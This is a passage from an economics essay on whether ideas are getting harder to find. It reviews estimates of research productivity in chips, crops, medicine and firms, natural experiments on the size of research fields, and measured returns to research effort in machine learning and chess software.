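Keeping the transistor count doubling on schedule therefore required about 14% more research effort with each doubling. The industry went through more than 21 doublings in this period, and a 14% increase compounded 21 or 22 times is roughly 18-fold. Even Asterisk, a magazine that published an essay arguing that ideas are not getting harder to find, called Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence in the study.

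Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year from 1960. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on breeding and genetically modifying seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. The increases are much smaller when research on pesticides and other crop protection is included: 5-fold for corn, 7-fold for soybeans, and 2-fold or less for cotton and wheat. Research productivity fell for every crop on both measures, except for cotton with crop protection included, where yields grew faster at the end of the period and effort rose only 1.7-fold.

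Research productivity in medicine has both fallen and risen. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend after 1970, while the drug industry's research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 were down by a factor of 5 overall. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved through lower mortality by the number of publications on clinical trials. The years saved per publication rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. In some fields, discoveries may become easier at first, as researchers learn how to look for them, and harder only later.

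The evidence from companies covers more of the economy but measures ideas less directly. Bloom and colleagues measured ideas by growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker at publicly traded US companies. Among the 469 companies with suitable sales data across three decades, research productivity fell by an average factor of 9, though it rose at about 12% of them. Part of the average decline may reflect companies getting older, since a young company can double its sales with a small laboratory and an established one usually can't. The sample also left out decades in which a company's sales shrank, but when Bloom and colleagues included such companies and set their growth to 1%, research productivity still fell nearly eightfold.

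### Estimates of β

The table gives β for the cases where output is a percentage growth rate. For the fourth column, Bloom and colleagues assumed, as a check, that researchers' wages had risen one percentage point a year faster than the official series shows. The last column is 2^β, the factor by which effort must rise to keep the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled. All the estimates assume λ is 1.

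| Technology | Research productivity, change per year | β | β with faster wage growth | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| Sales of listed companies | −11.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 times |
| US economy | −5.1% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 8.6 times |
| Cotton, seeds only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 times |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.5 times |
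| Wheat, seeds only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 5.7 | 111 times |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 13 times |
| Soybeans, seeds only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 5.5 | 79 times |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 3.8 | 2.9 | 14 times |
| Corn, seeds only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 147 times |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 23 times |

Chips have by far the lowest positive β, but research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chips improved so quickly. A small increase in difficulty at each doubling adds up when doublings come every two years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept hiring despite the rising cost because better chips are useful in almost every industry. A steep fall in output per researcher can therefore be a sign of a field with unusually good opportunities.

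The crop figures are much less certain. Including pesticide research changes every estimate of β by between 2.5 and 3.4, and changes the sign for cotton. The last column also extrapolates from only about one doubling of yields, between 1960 and 2015, compared with more than 21 doublings for chips. Some of the estimates also combine rising effort with slowing growth. For example, research productivity in corn fell by a factor of 52 on the seeds-only measure while effort rose by a factor of 23, so percentage growth in yields must have more than halved.

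### Depleted opportunities and crowding

Output per researcher can fall because the field has advanced or because it has more people in it. Dividing the idea production function by research effort separates the two:

growth rate of A / S = α · S^(λ−1) · A^(−β)

The term S^(λ−1) captures crowding, and A^(−β) captures everything that makes progress harder as the technology advances. A growing field shows both effects at once, because with more researchers, they get in each other's way more and use up the available improvements sooner. When improvements become harder to find, a company also has to hire more people to maintain its pace, which adds to the crowding.

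On a steady growth path, output per researcher falls at the same rate as effort rises, and crowding causes a share of 1 − λ of that fall. If λ is 0.5, crowding would account for half of the decline in the chip industry and harder problems for the other half. If λ is 0.2, the average of the published estimates, crowding would account for four fifths.

If a field shrank, crowding would ease, but the easy improvements already made would not become available again. Suppose the chip industry had cut its research effort in 2014 back to the level of 1971. If λ were 1, growth in transistor counts would have dropped from 35% a year to about 2%, and each researcher would have remained one eighteenth as productive as in 1971. If λ were 0.5, growth would have dropped only to about 8%, and each researcher would have become roughly four times as productive as before the cut.

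Bloom and colleagues give reasons for treating λ as 1. Research productivity would still trend downward if they halved the growth rate of effort, which they consider an extreme adjustment. They also expect crowding to be worse when a workforce doubles in a year than when it doubles over decades, because gradual growth gives a field time to train people and find separate problems for them. If so, λ could be higher for a century of growth than for a sudden expansion.

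β can be positive for reasons other than a shortage of good ideas. Sobkowicz (2026) reviews several in *Below the Surface*, including what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each newcomer has more to learn before doing original work, so researchers start later, specialise more and work in larger teams. As evidence, Bloom and colleagues cite the rising age at which inventors obtain their first patent. The burden grows as the field advances, so it belongs in β even if the supply of undiscovered ideas is unlimited.

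Changes in institutions are harder to fit into the equation. Sobkowicz describes a field experiment in which grant evaluators gave the most novel proposals lower ratings, and argues that competition for funding favours safe projects. Companies may also have shifted towards research that protects their market position. If these practices have become more common, output per researcher would fall for reasons that have little to do with a field's size or stage of development, and the usual calculation would wrongly attribute the fall to β.

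### Whether percentage growth is the right yardstick

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark at all.

Counting absolute gains instead reverses the result for chips. Transistor counts rose about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per year by the end of the period. Crop yields only roughly doubled, so counting bushels instead of percentages changes the result by a factor of about two, too little to cancel a fivefold or 23-fold increase in effort. Productivity in the whole US economy has risen only three- or fourfold since the 1930s, so the absolute gain per unit of research effort has still fallen by a factor of ten or more.

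Bloom and colleagues already used absolute measures for medicine, counting new drugs and years of life, and still found declines. They used percentages elsewhere because living standards have historically grown exponentially, and they wanted to know whether a constant number of researchers could sustain that growth.

### Less able recruits and missing research

A field that expands quickly may have to hire less talented people. Average output per researcher would then fall even if problems were no harder and nobody duplicated anyone else's work. Measuring effort as spending divided by wages should correct for part of this, since less productive researchers tend to earn less and so add less to measured effort. But the wage series covers all male graduates, and the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. The series would then rise too slowly and exaggerate the growth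 in effort. Assuming faster wage growth to correct for this lowers β in every case, but the general pattern remains.

Fort and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which research productivity falls because more workers, of varying ability, move from production into research. In that account the decline is temporary and ends once the share of workers in research stops rising. For a funder considering doubling a field's headcount, falling researcher quality is a real drawback of size. Bloom and colleagues adjust for researcher quality, and so leave out one reason a field with twice as many people might not progress twice as fast.

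Incomplete records could also create a false decline, because if early surveys missed research that later ones included, effort would appear to grow faster than it did. For chips, Bloom and colleagues collected data on research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, including early leaders such as Fairchild that are no longer well known. They used the share of each company's patents that were in semiconductors to estimate how much of its research concerned chips. Depending on the method, effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, which puts β between about 0.14 and 0.22.

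When Bloom and colleagues counted only Intel's research, they found a 347-fold increase. The blog Nintil therefore asks whether some companies, especially Intel, became worse at research. But Intel was a small start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so most of its increase reflects its growing share of the industry. A 347-fold rise would have brought that share to between 8% and 17%. Without Intel, even the narrowest measure of the industry's research effort would have risen more than sixfold. Worse management across the whole industry is harder to rule out, because it would look the same in these data as problems getting harder.

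Ideas from outside a field should make its researchers look more productive, because they add to the field's progress without adding to its research effort. They could make productivity falsely appear to decline only if they were more important at the start of the period than at the end. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for this in semiconductors.

### New fields as a way out

Every technology might run into diminishing returns while the economy avoids them by moving to new technologies, as it did from steam power to electricity and then to semiconductors. In the late 1990s several economists built this idea into their models to preserve Romer's result. They assumed that a larger population develops proportionally more products. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products and both numbers double, each product still has 10 researchers and improves at the same rate. The total number of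 researchers can then rise without speeding up growth, even if β is zero for every product.

Jones showed that this solution works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If products grow as population to the power 0.9, each doubling of population leaves every product with about 7% more researchers, and growth accelerates as in Romer's model. If the power is 1.1, each doubling leaves every product with about 7% fewer researchers, and its improvement eventually slows to nothing.

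The chip and crop results test these models directly because they follow single technologies. If the models were right, corn yields should have grown much faster as the number of researchers working on them rose, but they did not. Research productivity in the economy as a whole has also fallen, by a factor of 41. It should have stayed constant if all growth came from inventing new products.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining alternative to their conclusion, which they consider unlikely. The number of people searching for entirely new products, and their productivity, might have stayed constant while all the extra researchers went into improving old ones. They see no reason why a growing economy would keep the number of people searching for new products fixed if that work were so productive.

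New fields may slow the decline in a civilisation's overall rate of progress, but they do so partly by drawing researchers away from older fields. Whether an older field benefits depends on how much of the new fields' work is useful to it.

### The dispute over patents

Fort and colleagues present the most substantial recent challenge. Their census data show patents per dollar of research rising across US companies as a whole. They criticise Bloom and colleagues for inferring β from the gap between research effort and economic growth. Choosing a different β for each industry and period can fit any such gap, and the method doesn't test whether the growing stock of ideas causes the slowdown.

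In their data, listed companies have also become less representative. These companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers did most of the patenting in the 1970s but less than a third by the 2010s. Among listed companies, patents per research dollar fell, but citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents both rose relative to spending.

Fort and colleagues then followed individual companies to see how their patenting changed with their research budgets. A doubling of spending went with about 20% more patents in 1977 and 39% more in 2016 (elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48). These estimates are not causal, and patents rose less than proportionally in both years. But they contradict the idea that an extra dollar of research has become less effective at producing patents.

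Rising patents per dollar also contradict a positive β if each patent improves technology by the same percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume for ideas in general, because patents per researcher should then fall whenever β is above zero. But if patents add to a stock of ideas, as in Romer's equation, patents per researcher can rise with any β below 1. With β at 0.5, for example, researchers who have four times as many ideas to build on each find twice as many new ones, but the percentage each adds to the stock is half as large. To fully support Romer's prediction, patents per researcher would have to grow in proportion to the whole stock of ideas.

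The steady link between a company's patents and its productivity growth is evidence that patents have not become trivial. After 2002, factors common to all companies held growth back. Fort and colleagues suggest that one of these may be weaker spillovers, meaning that companies gain less from one another's ideas than they used to. If so, the returns to research across a whole field would have fallen even if each company's own research remained as rewarding to it as ever.

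## Whether size causes output: evidence from sudden changes in researcher numbers

Promising fields attract researchers. If a discovery makes a field more productive and more people then join it, the field becomes both larger and more productive, although its size did not cause its productivity. The same problem arises when comparing cities, because productive cities can attract inventors.

The error can be large. Suppose output per researcher doesn't depend on field size, and a new instrument doubles what each of a field's 1,000 researchers can do. Another 500 people join because of the instrument, and the field's output triples. An analyst who compared output with headcount would calculate a scaling exponent of 2.7, although the true value is 1. The estimate can also be too low, as in the chip industry, where companies hired more engineers because chips had become harder to improve.

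### What a natural experiment has to supply

The ideal test would be to double the number of researchers in randomly chosen fields. Nobody has done this, so economists look for natural experiments, which are events that change the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to a field's prospects. Wars, expulsions and early deaths can all qualify. Economists also need a comparison group unaffected by the event to estimate what would have happened without it.

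Most of these studies measure how the output of each researcher who was already there changes. If output per researcher changes by e% when the number of researchers rises by 1%, total output changes by about (1 + e)%, so the elasticity of total output is about 1 + e. If e is zero, returns are constant. If e is −0.5, total output rises by only about 0.5%, and if e is −1, it doesn't rise at all.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

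Mathematicians in the Soviet Union spent decades largely cut off from the West. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. They also specialised in different subjects from American mathematicians. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with this competition in mind.

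Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in the US before 1990. They calculated how closely each person's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects. They then compared how publications changed after 1992 for people with more and less overlap, allowing for each person's usual output and career stage.

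Mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet research became less productive. A mathematician whose mix of subjects correlated perfectly with the Soviet mix published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was uncorrelated. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published. But among American mathematicians who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3%.

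The loss doesn't seem to reflect a general decline in the subjects Soviet mathematicians favored. Borjas and Doran found an effect about as large when they allowed each of 63 fields of mathematics to follow its own path from year to year. Better papers didn't make up for the loss either. Among the quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research, the number of papers in the top 10% by citations fell by about 18%.

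Whether American mathematics produced more in total is a separate question, because the total includes the émigrés' own papers. The émigrés were exceptionally productive, averaging 27 papers each after 1992. Borjas and Doran predicted in two ways how much Americans would have published if the émigrés had never come. The first method extends the publishing patterns of 1970–1991 into the 1990s. The second uses data up to 2008 and removes the estimated effect of overlap.

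| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. To convert them into elasticities, we can measure the influx by the émigrés' papers, since counting the émigrés would ignore how productive they were. Their papers amounted to 3.9% of the predicted total in the first period and 5.7% in the second. With constant returns, total output would have exceeded the predictions by the same percentages. It was 2.5% below the first prediction and 3.8% above the second, so the elasticities are about −0.6 and 0.7.

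The second figure is more believable. The first prediction also fails for the Americans with the least overlap, who published 39% more than it implies, although the émigrés should have affected them least. But the second estimate is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.4, which includes both constant returns and no gain. Borjas and Doran's evidence that some Americans lost out is therefore much stronger than their evidence about total output.

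### A fixed number of jobs

The number of mathematicians looking for research jobs in the US rose sharply, but the number of jobs did not. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that award mathematics doctorates rose 2.3%, from 6,008 to 6,147. At the 82 leading institutions, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university research in mathematics declined slightly during the 1990s. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the US, and all refused.

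An émigré who found a research post therefore often took one that an American would otherwise have held. At any given time, American mathematicians whose work fully overlapped with Soviet research were about 50% more likely to stop publishing for good than those with no overlap, and the effect was much stronger among people with less than ten years' experience. When a department hired an émigré, its younger members became about 10 percentage points more likely to leave, while its older members were no more likely to leave. Those who moved usually went to institutions that published far less. Some left universities altogether, for example to work on Wall Street.

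These losses would probably have been much smaller if someone had funded new posts. A research funder who doubles a field's budget creates jobs for the newcomers without having to dismiss anyone. The Soviet episode shows what happens when more people compete for roughly the same number of jobs, so we can learn little from it about the λ that this funder wants to know.

Mathematicians compete for space in journals as well as for jobs. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis in other countries and compared the ten with the largest mathematical communities. Mathematicians with Soviet-style interests lost more in countries that received more émigrés, as competition for jobs would predict. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world, which competition for local jobs can't explain. With only ten countries, though, a few unusual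 countries could produce this second pattern.

If journals print a roughly fixed number of papers, the number of papers can't rise much even if mathematicians prove more theorems. Better papers could still replace worse ones, so Borjas and Doran also counted citations. They found about 4% more than they had predicted, but the margin of error was larger than the difference. They also point out that a dull theorem can later become the foundation of an important one, so the papers that displaced Americans would have written may have had value that citations to the papers published instead don't measure.

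American mathematicians did learn from the newcomers. The share of their citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, and even Soviet papers written before 1990 gained attention. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and no American could help him, until he asked the Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés did not produce more highly cited work than before, but they did avoid the fall in such work. People choose their co-authors, so the émigrés' help may not be the reason they avoided it.

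The effects on students were also mixed. Doctoral students with a Soviet adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3% of students had a Soviet adviser, and students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style problems did worse after 1992. Borjas and Doran estimate that the average student published slightly less because of the influx.

### German chemists and American patents

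The arrival of Jewish chemists from Nazi Germany, by contrast, seems to have increased patenting by US inventors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares US inventors' patents in the émigrés' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Both groups of fields were German specialities, so the comparison removes the effect of any general change in American interest in German chemistry. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. According to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), it stayed high into the 1950s.

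The émigrés who reached the US might have been those whose fields were about to flourish there. To avoid this problem, Moser and colleagues also used the pre-1933 fields of dismissed chemists to predict which fields would receive émigrés, since the dismissals did not depend on the prospects of American chemistry. They again found a substantial increase in US invention.

The two studies' findings on the productivity of existing researchers are closer than their headline results suggest. Moser and colleagues found that the émigré chemists attracted new researchers to their fields rather than making established inventors more productive. In mathematics, established researchers whose interests were similar to the newcomers' became less productive. Neither study found the effect that the contact theory of cities would predict, which is that newcomers generally raise the output of the people around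 them.

The main difference is therefore that the émigré chemists' fields gained American inventors, whereas there were few new jobs in mathematics. A company can hire another chemist if it expects the work to be profitable. The patent office can also grant as many patents as there are acceptable applications, while journals have a fixed number of pages.

The effect may also depend on how much the newcomers' expertise overlaps with that of local researchers. Borjas and Doran found the losses among Americans who already worked on Soviet-style problems. Experts with familiar methods mostly compete for existing problems, while those with unfamiliar methods can open up problems that nobody local was working on. The chemists may have brought more unfamiliar knowledge, but neither study measures this in a way that allows comparison.

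Patents in the émigrés' fields rose by about 31%. If established inventors' output stayed the same and the new inventors were equally productive, the number of inventors must have risen by about 31% too, making the elasticity about 1. This estimate is rough at best because it depends on the assumption about the new inventors' productivity.

Even an elasticity of 1 in these fields would not show that American chemistry gained overall, because some of the new researchers may have come from other branches of chemistry. A comparison between fields counts such a move twice, as a gain in one field and a loss in the other. Suppose two fields each have 100 inventors, every inventor gets one patent a year, and 13 or 14 inventors move from one field to the other. The receiving field will then have about 31% more patents than the other, but the total will still be 200.

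### Losing colleagues

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) uses the same dismissals to test what happens when researchers leave, drawing on records of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. From 1933 onwards, the Nazi government dismissed scientists for reasons unconnected with how promising their departments' research was. If scientists benefit from having able colleagues nearby, those who stayed but lost many colleagues should have become less productive than those who lost few.

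Waldinger found no evidence that scientists produced less after losing local colleagues, even very eminent ones. If department size doesn't affect output per researcher, a department that loses a tenth of its staff, of average ability, loses about a tenth of its output. The elasticity of a department's output with respect to its headcount is then about 1, much like the relation between patents and inventors in American cities.

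Some colleagues do matter. Borjas and Doran describe earlier studies in which Waldinger found that the doctoral students of expelled professors suffered, and Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found that the co-authors of eminent scientists became much less productive after those scientists died. These results are consistent with researchers gaining mainly from the people they work with directly. If so, doubling a field would do little for each member, since researchers don't have time for twice as many supervisors or co-authors.

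Losing colleagues in the same department is also different from a worldwide field shrinking. Many dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so their former colleagues could still read their papers and still had to compete with them. The German results are therefore evidence about whether proximity helps. They can't show whether researchers in a smaller field would duplicate less of each other's work or get attention more easily.

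### Inventors in larger clusters

Turner and Weil based their preferred estimate for cities on Moretti's study of American inventors, which had seemed to be the best evidence that nearby colleagues raise output. Moretti used patents filed between 1971 and 2007, and defined a cluster as all inventors in one city who work in the same research field. His main estimate of the elasticity was 0.0676 for each inventor's output, or 1.07 for the cluster's total output.

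Even comparing the same inventors at different times can mislead if they move to large clusters just as their careers take off, or if a local subsidy both attracts inventors and pays for more research. Moretti used two further tests to rule out these explanations, but Wiebe found errors in both in a comment titled *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, published in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026.

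The first test used inventors who moved between cities. If larger clusters raise output, someone who moves to a much larger cluster should start to patent more on arrival, and someone who moves to a smaller one should patent less. Moretti's regression did not use the change in cluster size caused by the move. Wiebe ran a version that did and found no effect. Cluster size may have no effect, or the patent records may misclassify some moves and so hide a real one.

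In the second test, Moretti used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to try to isolate changes in cluster size that did not come from local conditions. The program should have compared each city with itself in the previous period, but it had not sorted the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figures from another's. When Wiebe corrected this, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

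The basic correlation between cluster size and patenting remains, with an elasticity of 0.0588 in a sample that Wiebe's code can reproduce. But the main reason for thinking that larger clusters cause the extra patents no longer holds. Turner and Weil's estimate of how much the largest cities add to US patenting depends on that causal claim, and the true figure could be zero.

The extra patents may also be less valuable. Wiebe found that a 1% increase in cluster size goes with about 0.08% fewer citations per patent, whereas Moretti had reported an increase. Moretti's result depended heavily on how he handled patents with no citations. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, he added 0.00001 before taking logarithms, which greatly exaggerates the difference between no citations and one. Companies in large clusters may file more patents for use in lawsuits, which could explain the lower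 citation rate.

Wiebe's measure has its own weakness, because it divides each patent's citations among its inventors. Larger clusters have larger teams, so each inventor's share would be smaller even if the patents were equally good. A separate measure of patents' importance also declines as clusters grow, but the decline is no longer significant once Wiebe controls for each city's circumstances in each year.

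Other corrections favour large clusters. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, a plain-language account of the comment, Wiebe reports that the correlation is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones. If the relation were causal, making all clusters the same size would reduce the number of patents by about three times as much as Moretti calculated. After an adjustment for patent quality, the reduction would be about the same as he calculated. The evidence from inventors is much weaker than it appeared when Turner and Weil used it, but Wiebe has not shown that clusters are useless.

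### When an eminent scientist dies

Adding researchers may do little for a field if its leading members decide which ideas are considered. The early deaths of leading researchers offer a way to test this, because their timing is unrelated to how promising a subject is. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research areas in the life sciences after eminent scientists died. The title refers to a remark usually attributed to the physicist Max Planck, that new ideas are accepted when their opponents die.

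The dead scientist's collaborators published fewer articles in the area, while everyone else published more. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' output in the area rose by 8.6% on average. Many of the new articles came from people who had not previously worked in the area. These articles drew on a different body of earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

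The two changes partly cancel each other. If non-collaborators had written 80 of an area's 100 articles each year, an 8.6% increase would add about 7. Collaborators, who had written the other 20, would have to write about a third fewer to cancel the gain. The total could therefore have risen or fallen, depending on how much of the area's work the star's collaborators had done.

These figures can't be used to calculate an elasticity, because the number of people working in the area is itself an outcome. The death removes one person and also changes who chooses to enter. But the study does show that researchers can stay away from a subject they could contribute to, and Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and financial barriers kept them out.

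The evidence from the deaths partly supports Chu and Evans's view that established work keeps new ideas out. But they blame the number of papers, while this evidence points to the influence of a small group, which could be just as strong in a field of 200 people as in one of 20,000. A funder worried about closed fields might do better to reserve some money for outsiders than to keep the field small.

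### Moving researchers and adding researchers

These studies mostly concern researchers who moved, rather than people who entered research. The Soviet mathematicians and German chemists were already working in their fields before they emigrated, and an inventor who moves from a small cluster to a large one doesn't change the number of inventors in the country. Dismissals and deaths do remove people from their posts, but the studies of them cover a department or a small research area, rather than the worldwide field.

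A local elasticity can differ greatly from λ for the whole world. Suppose the world has 10,000 mathematicians and λ is 0.5. If 500 of them move from one country to another and work exactly as before, the receiving country gains all their papers, and if its own mathematicians are unaffected, a study there will find constant returns. World progress doesn't change. If the world instead trained 500 more mathematicians, an increase of 5%, progress would speed up by about 2.5%.

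λ can also be underestimated. If 500 immigrants each take the job of an equally productive local researcher, who then leaves research, the receiving country's output stays the same because it has no more researchers than before. Its elasticity then appears to be zero, even though λ could be 1.

A study that uses a comparison group also misses any effect that reaches everyone. If a new method published by an émigré helps researchers in the comparison group as much as those in the affected fields, the study won't detect that benefit. This was probably a small problem in mathematics. Only 5% of the references in the ten most American fields went to articles in Soviet-dominated fields, so the comparison group had little use for Soviet results. The problem would be more serious in a field where one technique spreads everywhere within a year or two.

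The changes were also too small to show what would happen if a workforce grew tenfold. Soviet émigrés' papers, for example, came to less than 6% of the predicted American total.

Studying sudden changes in research funding comes closer to answering a funder's question, because new money can create new posts. But some of the money goes on equipment and higher salaries, and new recruits may come from neighbouring fields, whose output then falls. To measure λ, an economist would need a shock that raised the number of researchers in a field worldwide without changing the field's prospects, and would then have to track a direct measure of technical performance.

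## How much machine learning has improved for each increase in research effort

Machine learning has had no worldwide shock from which to estimate λ, but its researchers test their methods on shared tasks that directly measure technical performance. An analyst who also knows how fast research effort has grown can estimate r, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Published estimates for software range from below 1 to about 4. Whether r is above 1 helps determine whether AI systems that do AI research would keep speeding up their own progress.

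### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency triples and the number of researchers doubles each year, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

The ratio is the same over a longer period. After four years, the field has 16 times as many researchers (4 doublings) and its methods are 81 times as efficient (6.3 doublings). Dividing 6.3 by 4 again gives 1.6. A ratio of percentage increases would rise from 2 (200/100) over one year to 5.3 (8,000/1,500) over four years.

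This shortcut is reliable only if both growth rates have been steady for long enough. When research effort speeds up or slows down, the technology takes time to settle at a new growth rate. Under the idea production function, a small departure from the steady rate halves in about 0.69/(λ × the growth rate of effort) years. If λ is 0.5, halving takes two years in a field that doubles its workforce annually, but almost 15 years in one that grows by 10% a year. Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut also works without steady growth if effort keeps rising and λ is very large, but few economists think λ is above 1.

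### How fast algorithms have improved

OpenAI researchers found that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brings together this result and several others.

| Task | Time for efficiency to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems | 16 months | 1.7 times |
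| Running image recognition systems | 15 months | 1.7 times |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3 times |
| Training language models | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Training translation systems | 4–6 months | 4–8 times |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months | 8 times |

The fastest rates come from rougher studies of short periods. For the video game Dota, efficiency doubled every 25 days, which would be a 25,000-fold improvement if it continued for a year.

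The estimate for language models covers 2012 to 2023 and is the most relevant to current AI, but the 95% confidence interval for its doubling time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an improvement of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. The estimate also omits improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. Forethought considers a doubling time of about six months more realistic. This is a compromise between the eight-month estimate and the roughly 3.6 months that the price of running language models of a given quality has taken to halve since late 2021. Some of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so the price trend overstates the improvement in software.

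Estimates can differ even for a single task. OpenAI estimates that the efficiency of training image recognition systems doubles every 16 months, while Erdil and colleagues use an estimate of 9 months for 2012–2022. Analysts also tend to study tasks on which AI has improved a great deal. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades. An estimate of r based only on the successes will probably overstate the returns that researchers could have expected when they started.

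### Chess and four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate r for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers regularly measure how well new versions play. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's ratings between 2013 and 2024 into algorithmic efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform.

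Their best estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which makes r about 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would therefore raise the rate of progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by 28%. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the data do not rule out an r of 1.

Chess has an advantage over the other fields because Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency, and because the amount of testing did not rise in step with efficiency. For the US economy, the correlation between effort and technology is 0.974, so 67 years of data are only about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. In chess, progress tended to be faster when developers ran more tests. If testing had no effect, a relation this strong would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000.

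However, the λ of 0.39 describes the effect of more testing, and the effect of more programmers could be quite different. Erdil and colleagues also point out that developers may put in more effort when the work looks promising, which could make testing seem more useful than it is.

Chess also shows how inaccurate the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other can be. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the full estimate of 0.83. With the lower r, a 23% annual increase in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so much of the recorded progress came from improvements that the developers could not have kept finding at that pace. Given the estimated λ, a departure from steady growth would take about eight years to shrink by half, and the record covers only 11 years.

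For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had just one figure for efficiency growth over the whole period. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject. The table also shows how fast that number must have grown, given the doubling time and the shortcut estimate.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in authors per year | r from the shortcut | r, median estimate | 90% interval for r |
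|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error, and is more efficient when it needs fewer trials. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources within fixed limits.

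Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method because one figure can't determine three unknown constants. They began with a wide range of plausible values for λ and β, which put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and then gave more weight to the values that fitted the figure. This narrowed the range considerably, but the results still depend on the starting assumptions, and a single figure isn't enough to test whether the equation is right.

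The intervals also rest on two doubtful assumptions, that the growth figures are correct and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort. Nobody directly measured the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance and a study which found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

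For computer vision, they counted only people whose papers also involved deep learning. There were few such people in 2012, which is why the number grew so quickly. If we instead counted everyone in computer vision, and that number had grown by 30% a year, the shortcut would give an r of 3.5. If we kept the original count but used OpenAI's 16-month doubling time, r would be only 0.8.

### From image recognition to AI as a whole

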